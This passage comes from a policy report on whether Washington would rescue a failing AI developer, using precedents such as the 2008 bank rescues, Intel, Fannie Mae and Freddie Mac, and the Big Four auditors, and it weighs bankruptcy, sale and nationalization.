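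Earlier rescues can make later ones harder. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that the Obama administration suffered because voters believed it had rescued the bankers and left ordinary people to fend for themselves. Politicians who remember this may refuse to help companies, or they may help covertly so that fewer voters notice.

### Do political connections help?

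Companies with political connections seem to receive more rescues, although we can learn little about the United States from the best international evidence. In *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006) studied 450 connected companies in 35 countries. They counted a company as connected if a politician was one of its top officers or held at least 10 percent of its voting shares at the start of 1997. They also counted companies run or partly owned by a minister's relative, and those with a documented friendship with a politician.

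The study matched each politically connected company with an unconnected one of similar market value, in the same country and industry where possible. It used English-language news reports from 1997 to 2002 to identify government rescues. Of the 450 connected companies, 51 (11.3 percent) received at least one bailout, compared with 20 (4.4 percent) of the 450 unconnected ones. Rescued companies with connections later performed worse than rescued companies without them, which suggests that governments had saved some weaker businesses because of their connections.

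The overall gap depends heavily on countries in financial trouble.

| Group | Connected companies rescued | Unconnected companies rescued |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 countries | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Countries with loans from the International Monetary Fund or World Bank | 21.1% | 7.4% |
| Countries without such loans | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| All except Malaysia and Thailand | 6.8% | 3.9% |

The difference in countries without such loans, which include the United States, could easily be due to chance. Only ten of the connected companies were American, and one received a bailout. Faccio and colleagues' overall result still held when they excluded particular countries or industries and allowed for differences such as company size and debt.

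More fundamentally, these rates cover all companies, not just failing ones. Connected companies had more debt on average, so they may have needed help more often. The study's definition of a connected company also fits American politics poorly. American companies mostly seek influence through lobbying, campaign donations and hiring former officials, none of which the study measured.

Studies of the 2008 bank rescues are more relevant. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura, in *The Politics of Government Investment* (2012), found that politically connected companies were more likely to get money from the bank rescue fund, and that the government's investments in them did worse than its investments in unconnected companies. *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* also linked lobbying and political connections to banks' chances of getting support. Akey, Gupta and Lewellen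 (2025), in *Politics and Finance*, list bailouts, government contracts and cheaper debt among the benefits companies gain from political ties.

Given this evidence, connections probably help when officials must choose among companies with similar problems. They are much less likely to lead to a rescue when officials see no danger beyond the company itself. Lehman had many connections in Washington and Spirit had the president's public support, but neither was rescued.

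### Did rescues leave fewer competitors?

Rescues left American banking more concentrated. In 2008 and early 2009, JPMorgan Chase absorbed Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo merged with Wachovia. The government encouraged these deals and helped negotiate some of them. Banks had been merging since the 1980s for other reasons, but the crisis combined some of the largest within a few months. In 2023, regulators let JPMorgan, already the largest bank, buy the failed First Republic Bank. The four largest banks now hold more than $9 trillion in assets, and according to the Open Markets Institute, the smallest of them is nearly three times as large as the fifth-largest bank.

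The effect on airlines is less clear. Each of the four largest carriers bought a smaller rival between 2008 and 2013, long after the 2001 rescue. High costs and repeated bankruptcies were probably more important causes of these mergers. If anything, the 2001 grants kept some weak airlines in business longer.

The industrial rescues sometimes preserved competition. The government's guarantee of Lockheed's loans kept a third American maker of large airliners in the market until Lockheed dropped the L-1011 in the early 1980s. GM and Chrysler both survived as competitors to Ford, and Chrysler was taken over by the Italian carmaker Fiat rather than by an American rival.

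Refusing help can also leave fewer competitors. Verizon, one of the largest telephone companies, bought what remained of WorldCom in 2006. McDowell News' *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down* reports that when Spirit closed, JetBlue quickly announced flights to 11 new cities from one of Spirit's main airports, and shares in JetBlue and Frontier rose. In January 2024, a federal judge had blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit to protect competition, but Spirit still left the market. Sitaraman (2026) argues in *How to Think About Spirit’s Failure—and the Airline Crisis* that if such airlines can survive only through a merger or a bailout, the industry has a deeper problem.

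The effect on competition therefore depends mainly on who owns the company afterwards. Concentration rises most when the government arranges a sale to a large rival, even if it spends little public money. If the rescued company stays independent, customers can still choose between suppliers, but competitors that managed without help face a rival that can borrow more cheaply because the government backs its debt. GAO advised Congress to count that harm to competitors as part of the cost of any rescue.

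## Would Washington rescue an AI company?

The US government would probably not guarantee OpenAI's or Anthropic's debts unless their failure threatened the wider financial system. It is much more likely to help companies they depend on, such as lenders, chipmakers and power suppliers, and it already supports some of these. President Trump might also have the government buy shares in an AI developer, but the money he could spend without a new law is small compared with OpenAI's losses.

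### What OpenAI asked for and took back

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for AI infrastructure, a promise of public money or a guarantee if private finance fails. She said a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same equipment. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9 to 5 percent, the borrower would save $4 billion a year and taxpayers would carry the risk of default.

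Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments. Sam Altman said the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. But he also said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, so his denial covered OpenAI's own data centres but did not rule out help for its suppliers.

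OpenAI had already asked for a different kind of help. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, it proposed widening a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres, servers and parts for the power grid. At that rate, a company that bought $10 billion of qualifying equipment would save $3.5 billion in tax. Congress does not appear to have granted the request. Leicht complains in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that critics miscast such proposals as bids for a bailout. The complaint seems right for a credit that any healthy company could claim, although it would still be an expensive subsidy for some of the world's richest companies.

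David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to Friar by ruling out a federal bailout. Later that month he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". The Open Markets Institute reads that as an early hint of a plea for help. Sacks's two statements are compatible, because an official can refuse to save any particular company and still want to keep the investment boom going.

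Leicht thinks OpenAI has more to gain from looking too big to fail than from an actual rescue. Lenders feel safer if they expect the state to step in, and officials hesitate to withdraw support from a company whose collapse they would have to explain. On this view, Friar's remark hurt OpenAI because it forced the White House to publicly refuse a bailout. That refusal may not hold in a crisis, since officials quickly abandoned their position on securities firms in 2008.

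### When the government becomes a shareholder

Altman has since proposed giving the government part of OpenAI, which VandeHei and Allen describe as a 5 percent stake held through a sovereign wealth fund. Such a fund invests on the government's behalf and could pay returns directly to Americans, as Alaska's does with its oil money. The plan is preliminary and would probably need Congress's approval. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought this autumn, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion.

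*AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that Trump is interested in government stakes too. His administration has already bought 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which lost almost $19 billion in 2024. It agreed in August 2025 to pay $8.9 billion, using grants that Congress had approved for chip factories and secure military chips but that Intel had not yet received. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

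The Intel deal was at most a mild form of rescue. It was a poor bargain for Intel's shareholders in one respect, because the government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was about $24.80, and Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to receive as grants. But the deal gave Intel cash sooner and with fewer conditions, and it signalled that Washington wanted the company to survive.

The price would determine whether a government stake in an AI developer amounts to a bailout. If OpenAI gave the government shares for nothing, its owners would be helping taxpayers. If the government paid $62.5 billion for 5 percent of a company that private investors valued at $600 billion, it would get shares worth $30 billion, and the other $32.5 billion would be a gift. The Open Markets Institute warns that companies with very high valuations can present almost any request for public money as an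 investment opportunity.

Even if the government got its stake for free, it would lose money whenever the company's shares fell, which could make officials more willing to protect the company from competitors, lawsuits or bankruptcy. The government acquired a stake in Intel without a vote in Congress on the deal, but only because Congress had already set aside money for the chip industry. Congress does not appear to have set aside a comparable sum for AI developers.

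### Is the new permitting law a hidden bailout?

Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other large projects, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call it a covert bailout of the AI industry, a term they take from Block, but concede that nothing in the law explicitly charges taxpayers for rescuing AI companies (*How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, 2026).

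The law does help AI companies. A shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI data centres, as Blum (2026) points out in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill, Not a Pro Data Center* (2026) rejects the emphasis on data centres. Both are partly right, since a new power line can serve a wind farm, a data centre and a town at once.

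But the law also makes data centres pay more by directing federal regulators to charge large ones for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres could pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under the previous policy. The payments would be spread over the next decade, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), so the extra charge averages $3.5 billion a year across all data centres. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) models the bill as introduced in September. It projects that the bill would lower households' annual electricity costs by $50 to $78 in 2040, partly by stopping utilities from charging other customers for data centres' costs.

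The permitting law fits Block's definition poorly because it isn't aimed at companies in financial distress. It covers many industries, and most of the large companies building data centres are profitable. It would also do little for a developer in trouble, since a company that has lost its customers doesn't need more electricity. And an interstate high-voltage line takes ten years to build on average, according to King and colleagues, while OpenAI may need new money by 2028.

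A second bill could weaken this answer. On 3 December the Senate unanimously passed S. 5848, which would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet access or other communications services from paying for some grid upgrades (Johnson, 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). Lawyers at the environmental group Earthjustice think the exemption might extend to cloud computing and to services such as ChatGPT and Claude, although they call its effect uncertain. The House was expected to vote around 8 December, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority there. If it passes and regulators read it broadly, AI companies would get the faster permits without paying most of the grid costs.

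Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer give better examples elsewhere. In the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from rules on packaging loans into bonds, which makes such debt easier to sell across the financial system. In November, as investors were selling AI shares, the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Neither measure clearly saves a failing company, but the first could spread losses from a crash to more investors, which would strengthen the case for a rescue later.

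### What officials could do without Congress

The Federal Reserve can no longer rescue an individual AI company as it rescued AIG. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend to businesses other than banks in "unusual and exigent" circumstances. Since 2010, it may do so only with the Treasury secretary's approval and through a programme open to a broad group of borrowers. The Federal Reserve's rules require at least five companies to be eligible. The programme may not exist to help one specific company avoid bankruptcy, and insolvent companies may not borrow from it. The loans must have enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses.

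A broad programme could still help the AI industry. In March 2020, when the pandemic froze the bond market, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy the bonds of large American companies. It eventually set a limit of $750 billion but bought only about $14 billion, because the announcement alone was enough to get private investors lending again. To qualify, a company generally needed a good credit rating from before the crisis. Amazon and Microsoft would probably have qualified, but OpenAI, which has no credit rating, would not.

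The most likely use of this power in an AI crash is therefore to keep credit flowing to cloud companies and investment funds. That could protect some of OpenAI's creditors from losses without giving OpenAI any money. Whether the lending counted as a bailout would depend on whether the borrowers were sound companies caught in a panic or ones that would have failed anyway.

The Defense Production Act offers a more direct route. It lets the president make or guarantee loans, or promise to buy goods, to expand industries that national defence needs. The Pentagon relied on the act in July 2025 when it agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earth metals. The act generally forbids guarantees whose main purpose is to prevent a bankruptcy, but the president can override that by certifying to Congress that the bankruptcy would directly and seriously harm defence production.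 A similar argument failed for Penn Central in 1970.

Money is the larger obstacle. The act's fund gets less than $1 billion in most years, and $1 billion would cover OpenAI's expected cash loss for about eight days. A 2025 law allowed a Pentagon lending office to make up to $100 billion in loans for critical minerals and related industries and technologies. A loan for chip materials would fit that purpose far better than one for OpenAI's cloud bills.

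The Energy Department also lends to power companies. It made a $1 billion loan to reopen a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centres. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists this loan among the ways the government already supports AI. Such a loan lowers the cost of power for a profitable customer, but an AI developer could not use it to pay its staff or lenders.

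Officials could also give a developer larger contracts. The Climate and Community Institute argues that government purchases, especially for the military and surveillance, help create a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail". If an agency paid $10 billion for services worth $6 billion, the extra $4 billion would be a covert rescue. Outsiders might not notice it if the contract was secret.

Almost anything larger needs Congress, including cash grants, new tax credits, a rescue fund like the one created in 2008 and a guarantee big enough to cover OpenAI's commitments. A president can stretch existing programmes, as Bush did for the carmakers, but he had a $700 billion fund to draw on.

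### The arguments for a rescue

Matthew Scherer, who co-wrote the article on the permitting law, also wrote the Open Markets Institute's report against a bailout. In it, he tries to anticipate every argument the companies might make for one. The four most important concern economic growth, competition with China, defence and contagion.

**Growth.** Supporters of a rescue could use Sacks's argument that the economy depends on AI investment. The Open Markets Institute answers that later data suggest AI added little, if anything, to American output in 2025. Both can be partly right, because statisticians subtract imports when calculating output. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $70 billion on imported chips and equipment, investment rises by $100 billion but output rises directly by only $30 billion. So if the boom ended, foreign suppliers would bear much of the fall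 in spending.

This weakens the growth argument but doesn't refute it, because falling share prices would still lead households to spend less. The better objection is that rescuing one developer would not restore the boom. Cloud companies would stop building data centres if they saw too few customers, whether or not OpenAI still existed. If the government wanted to limit a recession, it could send money to households or spend more on public works.

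Ted Cruz and Trump have both argued that the United States must beat China in AI, though they were arguing against state regulation, not for a bailout. The Open Markets Institute rejects competition with China as a reason for a rescue. It argues that leading in chatbots and similar systems is not worth the cost, since the technology has shown no clear effect on productivity and has no clear path to profit.

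That reply relies on an outdated view of AI's abilities. The institute wrote in its report, finished around March 2026, that generative AI tends to break down on "even moderately complex tasks". AI agents now often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim that businesses are struggling to find uses for AI also no longer looks plausible, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown, although high revenue doesn't guarantee a profit.

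More capable AI strengthens the case for keeping the technology in American hands. But it also makes a bailout less necessary, because a developer with a valuable model and loyal customers is easier to reorganize or sell. Competition with China depends on the researchers and the models, not the shareholders. But a foreign buyer could acquire a model or hire away a whole research team during a bankruptcy. The government can already block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, but it can't stop most researchers from taking jobs abroad.

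**Defence.** The Open Markets Institute cites serious errors in military tests of AI systems and a warning from Army War College strategists that commanders rely on such systems too much. It recommends paying for useful military research through agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But its report also describes a targeting system built on Anthropic's Claude that American forces appear to have used in the Iran war. The armed forces could therefore have come to depend on AI even if it is unreliable.

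An AI developer making Lockheed's argument would need to show that nobody else could quickly take over its work. Several other companies sell models to the Pentagon, so the military could probably switch, though it would need time to test a replacement on classified networks. A short contract to keep the old system running during the tests would cost far less than a rescue.

The companies could argue that an early rescue would cost less than waiting until losses have spread from developers to investment funds and then to banks. Scherer compares this kind of contagion to falling dominoes, and answers that officials can stop it by protecting the funds and banks instead of rescuing the developers.

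This argument is persuasive for OpenAI, which has no depositors, but it doesn't solve the lenders' problem. Insurers and pension funds have helped finance data centres, and the institute itself wants the government to protect policyholders and retirees after a crash. It would be hard to do that during a panic without also helping the funds' managers or other creditors. Some economists have proposed a "speed bankruptcy" for financial companies, in which a failed company's creditors immediately take it over from its shareholders, but Congress has not adopted it.

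The carmakers' argument about jobs would be much weaker for AI developers. According to the Open Markets Institute, OpenAI has about 4,000 employees, while General Motors had 242,000 in 2008. Leicht adds that most of OpenAI's staff live in California, a state that matters little in presidential elections because it reliably votes Democratic. Construction workers and towns with half-built data centres might have more political influence, but the government could help them directly.

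All these arguments would become more persuasive if something outside the AI industry caused the crash, a scenario the Open Markets Institute calls the "lucky recession". If a war or a trade crisis cut off funding for every risky business, AI companies could present themselves as innocent victims, as the airlines did in 2001 and 2020. The institute replies that a shock can expose a weakness that was already there, but officials may not have time to work out whether it has.

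### Bankruptcy, sale or nationalization

A bankrupt AI developer could keep its service running. Under Chapter 11, creditors must stop collecting debts while the company reorganizes. The company can cancel contracts it no longer wants, leaving the suppliers to claim damages alongside other creditors. New lenders can get priority over old ones, which encourages them to finance the company's running costs.

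Bankruptcy could suit a company whose main problem is the cost of future growth. Suppose a developer takes in $50 billion a year but loses $25 billion, because it spends $30 billion on serving its customers and $45 billion on research, spare computing power and interest. If bankruptcy lets it stop paying interest and spend less on research and spare computing power, reducing the $45 billion to $15 billion, it makes $5 billion a year and can keep operating while the court decides who will own it.

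An AI company in bankruptcy could fall behind its competitors. Most of its customers can leave within months, and they might do so if it released no new models. Staff who had taken much of their pay in shares would have little reason to stay. The chips would also lose value quickly, so creditors could lose much of what they hoped to recover if the case lasted two or three years. An AI bankruptcy would probably have to be as fast as the carmakers', and the government might again have to lend money to make that possible.

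A quick sale to a larger technology company would avoid much of this delay. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have the computing power to keep a failed developer's models running. But the sale would do lasting harm to competition, as the bank mergers of 2008 did. If Google bought Anthropic, one company would control two of the leading model families. The Open Markets Institute therefore wants regulators to stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the smaller cloud companies in a fire sale. Blocking these sales could reduce what creditors receive and leave no buyer who can act in time.

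Schneier and Sanders propose a third course, in which the government would take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them, and split each company in two. Congress would oversee the research side, which would work like a national laboratory. Local or regional bodies would run the computing side like a public water or power utility, with regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

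The plan would not be a bailout if the government waited for bankruptcy and paid creditors no more than the business was worth. The Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, so nationalizing a company before it failed could be extremely expensive. Taxpayers would then cover the running costs. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research budget at $200 billion, and OpenAI's expected cash loss this year is more than a fifth of that. A public laboratory could spend far less if it stopped trying to match every competitor's newest model.

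Pay would be another problem, because federal salaries for most specialists stop at around $200,000 and leading AI researchers earn many times that. Private contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories and can pay somewhat more, so the government could copy that arrangement. Even so, many of the best researchers would probably leave for Google or Meta.

| Outcome | Who bears the losses | Does the service continue? | Effect on competition |
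|---|---|---|---|
| Public guarantee or cheap loan | Taxpayers, if the company fails later | Yes | The developer stays independent but borrows more cheaply than its rivals |
| Bankruptcy and reorganization | Shareholders first, then lenders and suppliers | Probably, if someone pays the running costs | A smaller independent developer may survive |
| Sale to a larger technology company | Shareholders, and lenders if the price is low | Probably | One fewer independent developer |
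| Nationalization after bankruptcy | Old owners and creditors, with taxpayers paying for later losses | Yes, if Congress keeps funding it | A public developer that need not make a profit |

Of these, a bankruptcy that keeps the service running seems best for taxpayers and competition, provided the developer can cover its daily costs. If the company ran out of cash suddenly, it would probably be sold, because buyers can act faster than Congress.

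### Who would vote for a bailout?

A vote to rescue an AI company would be very unpopular after the November 2026 elections. Voters' anger at data centres over electricity bills, water and noise was an issue in races and ballot measures across the country. A new Democratic majority takes its seats in Congress in January. On 20 November, Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, who work for the same group, had argued in August that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to bail out the industry.

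Many on the right object too. Leicht names Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as the most visible Republicans positioning themselves against AI. Kyrylenko, writing in the conservative magazine The New American, opposes government stakes in AI companies because they would concentrate power in Washington. A bailout would therefore face opposition from people who dislike helping billionaires and from people who dislike government ownership. A rescue that wiped out shareholders might satisfy the first group but offend the second.

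The votes on the permitting law suggest that less direct help can still pass. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the law deeply divided Democrats, but 15 of their senators, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, and 46 of their House members voted for it. Hawley and Mike Rounds were the only Republican senators against it. Many supporters wanted cheaper power or more clean energy, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they would help OpenAI. But the votes show that politicians will back a measure that benefits data centres if it also offers something to voters.

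Opposition could also weaken quickly in a panic. On 29 September 2008, weeks before an election, the House rejected the bank rescue by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell almost 9 percent that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version by 263 to 171. An AI crash that hit pensions and banks could put similar pressure on the new Congress. If only AI investors lost money, the pressure would be much weaker.

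Trump will still be president for two years and could use existing programmes for a rescue without the approval of the new majority in Congress. Congress could pass a bill forbidding this, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

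## Would the board make a rescue more likely?

The board would probably have little effect on the chance of a rescue if it kept to tests, incident reports and audits. It could make a rescue more likely if it left only a few companies able to train frontier models, or if lenders came to believe that the government would rescue the board's members. But a board that slowed the race might also lead the companies to borrow less, which would make them less likely to need a rescue.

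### If one company fails, can others take its place?

The day after OpenAI's finance chief mentioned a backstop, David Sacks gave the simplest reason for refusing a bailout. He wrote on 6 November 2025 that the US had at least five major frontier companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (quoted in Albergotti, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, 2025). He had also counted five American competitors in August, but added that "this could change" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Fortune (2025) noted that it wasn't clear which companies he meant.

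If only three equal companies were left and one closed, each survivor would have to serve 50 percent more customers, compared with 25 percent more if one of five closed. That would be difficult but probably possible, because the failed company's data centres would be available to rent. Leicht expects other users to absorb most of the computing power and staff after a crash, though at lower prices. Albergotti thinks that technology companies are mainly groups of talented people, and that a failure usefully scatters them.

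Sacks's argument could therefore hold for the first failure, even with three companies. It would be much weaker if a second company were in trouble, because letting it fail would leave a monopoly.

The cause of the failure matters more than the number of competitors. If each company has a 20 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own, the chance that all of them fail is small with either three companies (0.8 percent) or five (0.03 percent). But if investors abandon the whole industry, the companies fail for the same reason, and having five helps much less. Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail and the rest of the industry survive. That seems too strong for Google and Meta, which earn most of their money outside AI, but it could well be true of Anthropic and the smaller cloud companies.

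Competition with China could also make officials want several strong developers. Albergotti quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argues that public money is "the natural endpoint" if winning the AI race is a matter of national survival. Leicht points out that a crash would undermine this argument, because voters could ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue forecasts.

As reported, the board would leave Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon free to train their own models. It could reduce the field to three companies only if developers needed its approval for something essential, such as cloud computing.

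### What happened when only four auditors were left

The large accounting firms show how officials may behave when an industry has few companies left. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest, with obstruction of justice for destroying documents about its client Enron. Many clients left before a jury convicted the firm that June, and Andersen had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that the remaining four firms audited over 78 percent of American public companies, and that their clients made 99 percent of all public company sales.

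Three years after Andersen's conviction, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, one of the remaining four. The firm admitted to selling tax shelters that produced more than $11 billion in false losses for wealthy clients. A conviction would probably have destroyed it, because the SEC bars convicted felons from auditing the companies it oversees. The Justice Department charged KPMG with conspiracy but agreed to defer the prosecution if the firm paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and set up an ethics programme. Prosecutors dropped the charge in January 2007 after the firm complied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

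Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained the decision by saying that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and "even have an impact on the national economy" (Gonzales (2005), in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*). He didn't mention Andersen, but Rediff (2005) reported that government lawyers wanted to avoid a repeat of the thousands of job losses that followed the firm's prosecution.

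In 2008 GAO simulated the loss of one of the four largest audit firms. It measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so five equal firms would score 2,000 and three would score 3,333. Losing the smallest of the four would raise the score for the whole audit market from 2,300 to about 3,000. Smaller firms were unlikely to replace it. Of the 95 large companies that had left one of the biggest auditors since 2003, 88 went to another of the biggest. And 74 percent of midsize and smaller audit firms didn't want more large clients. GAO warned that the big firms might come to believe they were "too few to fail" and take more risks. *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*, in Accounting Today, quotes this warning.

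This is the best evidence for the link between fewer competitors and government protection, but it is only one pair of cases. The offences differed, and KPMG cooperated. KPMG also received no public money, so this was leniency rather than a bailout. Leniency may be the more likely danger in AI too. If only three developers were left, a regulator might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model when doing so could bankrupt its owner.

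The auditors were also harder to replace than AI developers are now. The law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, whereas nobody has to buy AI. In 2006 KPMG alone had over 2,600 more professional staff than the four midsize accounting firms combined. Meta and Microsoft, by contrast, already have the money and computing power to serve many of a failed developer's customers.

### The guarantee that Congress never gave

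Lenders may expect a rescue even when the government says it would not provide one. The clearest American example is the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They belong to private shareholders, but Congress created them to make mortgages easier to get. They buy mortgages from banks, bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors.

Those securities carried a statement that they were not obligations of the US government. Investors still expected the government to back them, partly because the two companies had federal charters and a credit line with the Treasury, and because the government had helped similar companies before. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015) cites studies that found the two could borrow at interest rates 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower than their own finances justified.

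The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated what this was worth by comparing the companies' borrowing costs with those of large banks and other financial firms, then adding up the savings over the expected life of each year's new debt. It did the same for the mortgage securities, and included the companies' exemptions from taxes and fees. In testimony to Congress, CBO's director Crippen (2001), in *Federal Subsidies for the Housing GSEs*, put the subsidy to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at $10.6 billion for 2000. The companies passed $6.7 billion on to home buyers through lower interest rates and kept $3.9 billion for shareholders and other stakeholders. The total was $13.6 billion including the Federal Home Loan Banks, a third group of government-sponsored lenders. CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* put that total at $23 billion for 2003.

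Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac objected that they received no direct payments from the government and that efficiency explained part of their advantage. CBO replied that other financial companies would gladly pay for the same privileges. However, CBO's estimate is uncertain because very few private companies had credit ratings as good as those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Cheap borrowing helped the two companies grow. They owned or guaranteed 7 percent of the country's single-family mortgage debt in 1981 and 40 percent in 2007. The safety regulator Congress created for them in 1992 could not raise their minimum capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, or wind up a company that failed. Early in 2008, as house prices fell, the regulator loosened its limits so that the companies could buy and guarantee more mortgages. By the middle of that year, their capital was only about 1 percent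 of the mortgage risk they carried.

In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. The two companies had drawn $187.5 billion from the Treasury by 2011. Their creditors got their money, while the old shareholders lost almost everything. The companies later paid the Treasury about $300 billion in dividends, but taxpayers had taken on a very large risk. Government control was meant to be temporary, but seventeen years later it was still in place, and the government had promised the companies up to $254.1 billion more if they needed it, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026).

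The same mechanism could work for an AI developer. The extra interest that lenders need to cover expected losses is roughly

d × (1 − r) × (1 − g),

where *d* is the yearly chance of default, *r* is the share of their money that lenders would recover, and *g* is the chance that the government would pay them in full. If *d* is 5 percent and *r* is 40 percent, lenders who expect no rescue need an extra 3 percent a year. If they think a rescue is as likely as not, they need only 1.5 percent. On $100 billion of debt, that belief would save the company $1.5 billion a year. It would also encourage the company to borrow more, which makes failure likelier. This is moral hazard, and it doesn't require the government to promise anything.

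Lenders would see the planned board as a weaker sign of government backing than a federal charter, because the board would have no public supervisor, credit line or tax exemption. Even FINRA, which does have a federal supervisor, gives its members no claim to a rescue. Lehman Brothers' brokerage was a member when Lehman went bankrupt. Anthropic's lenders also don't seem to expect a rescue, since they charge 9 percent interest on its chip notes.

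Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also far more dangerous to the financial system than any AI developer is today. They held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. Banks and insurers owned large amounts of their securities, and foreign central banks and other official institutions held almost $1 trillion of them. Frame and colleagues argue that a default could have made investors doubt the US government's own credit.

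But the case shows that official denials may not convince lenders. Sacks's refusal and Altman's statement that OpenAI should be allowed to fail are no firmer than a disclaimer printed on every security. Lenders would have more reason to disbelieve them if Congress required the board's approval to train frontier models and only a few companies had it.

### A legal limit on accident costs

Nuclear power shows how the public can take on an industry's risks long before any company is in trouble. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would cover only a small part of what a severe reactor accident might cost. Each large American plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total for about 95 reactors.

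The owners owe nothing beyond about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest. After a $50 billion accident, taxpayers or victims would bear about $34 billion.

Congress created the cap 22 years before the industry's self-regulatory body, INPO, existed, so INPO played no part in creating it. The cap doesn't protect companies from bad investments. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 after spending too much on the Seabrook nuclear plant. A government may still rescue a company whose liability has no cap. Japanese law set no limit on what Tokyo Electric Power owed after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the company couldn't pay, and the state took control of it the next year with ¥1 trillion of public money.

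AI developers have no comparable federal cap. The board could make one more likely, because Congress might limit the damages owed by companies that met the board's standards. A cap would move accident costs to the public, but it would not save a developer that had run out of customers. An American cap would also cover less of the risk from AI than from nuclear power, because an AI system could do damage in many countries at once, and foreign courts could ignore the limit.

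### Closer ties to the government

A government that owns part of a company has a reason to keep it from failing, but the proposals for public stakes in AI developers did not come from the board. In June 2026 Sacks, the former White House AI czar, criticized a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government a 50% stake in the AI companies, according to Ma (2026). Congress could pass such a bill even if the three companies dropped their plans for a board.

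The board might add personal ties to the government, since several candidates for its leading posts are former senior officials who could reach current officials quickly in a crisis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can already do that, so the difference would probably be small.

Government supervision of the board could matter more. If a federal agency approved the board's rules and a member then collapsed after a safety failure, the agency would share the blame, so it might prefer to keep the company going while it looked for a buyer. But government supervision is also the best protection against a board that serves its founders.

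### Who would hold a failed developer's models?

An AI developer's bankruptcy would raise a security problem that an airline's would not. The company's most valuable asset might be its model weights, which anyone with access can copy. If the model could help someone attack power grids or build a biological weapon, even one theft would be dangerous.

A company that runs out of cash may lose the people who guard those files. Its creditors will want the highest price, which the most careful buyer may not offer. The government's power to block foreign purchases would not stop a sale to an American company with poor security. Officials might therefore feel they had to step in within days, even if other developers could serve its customers.

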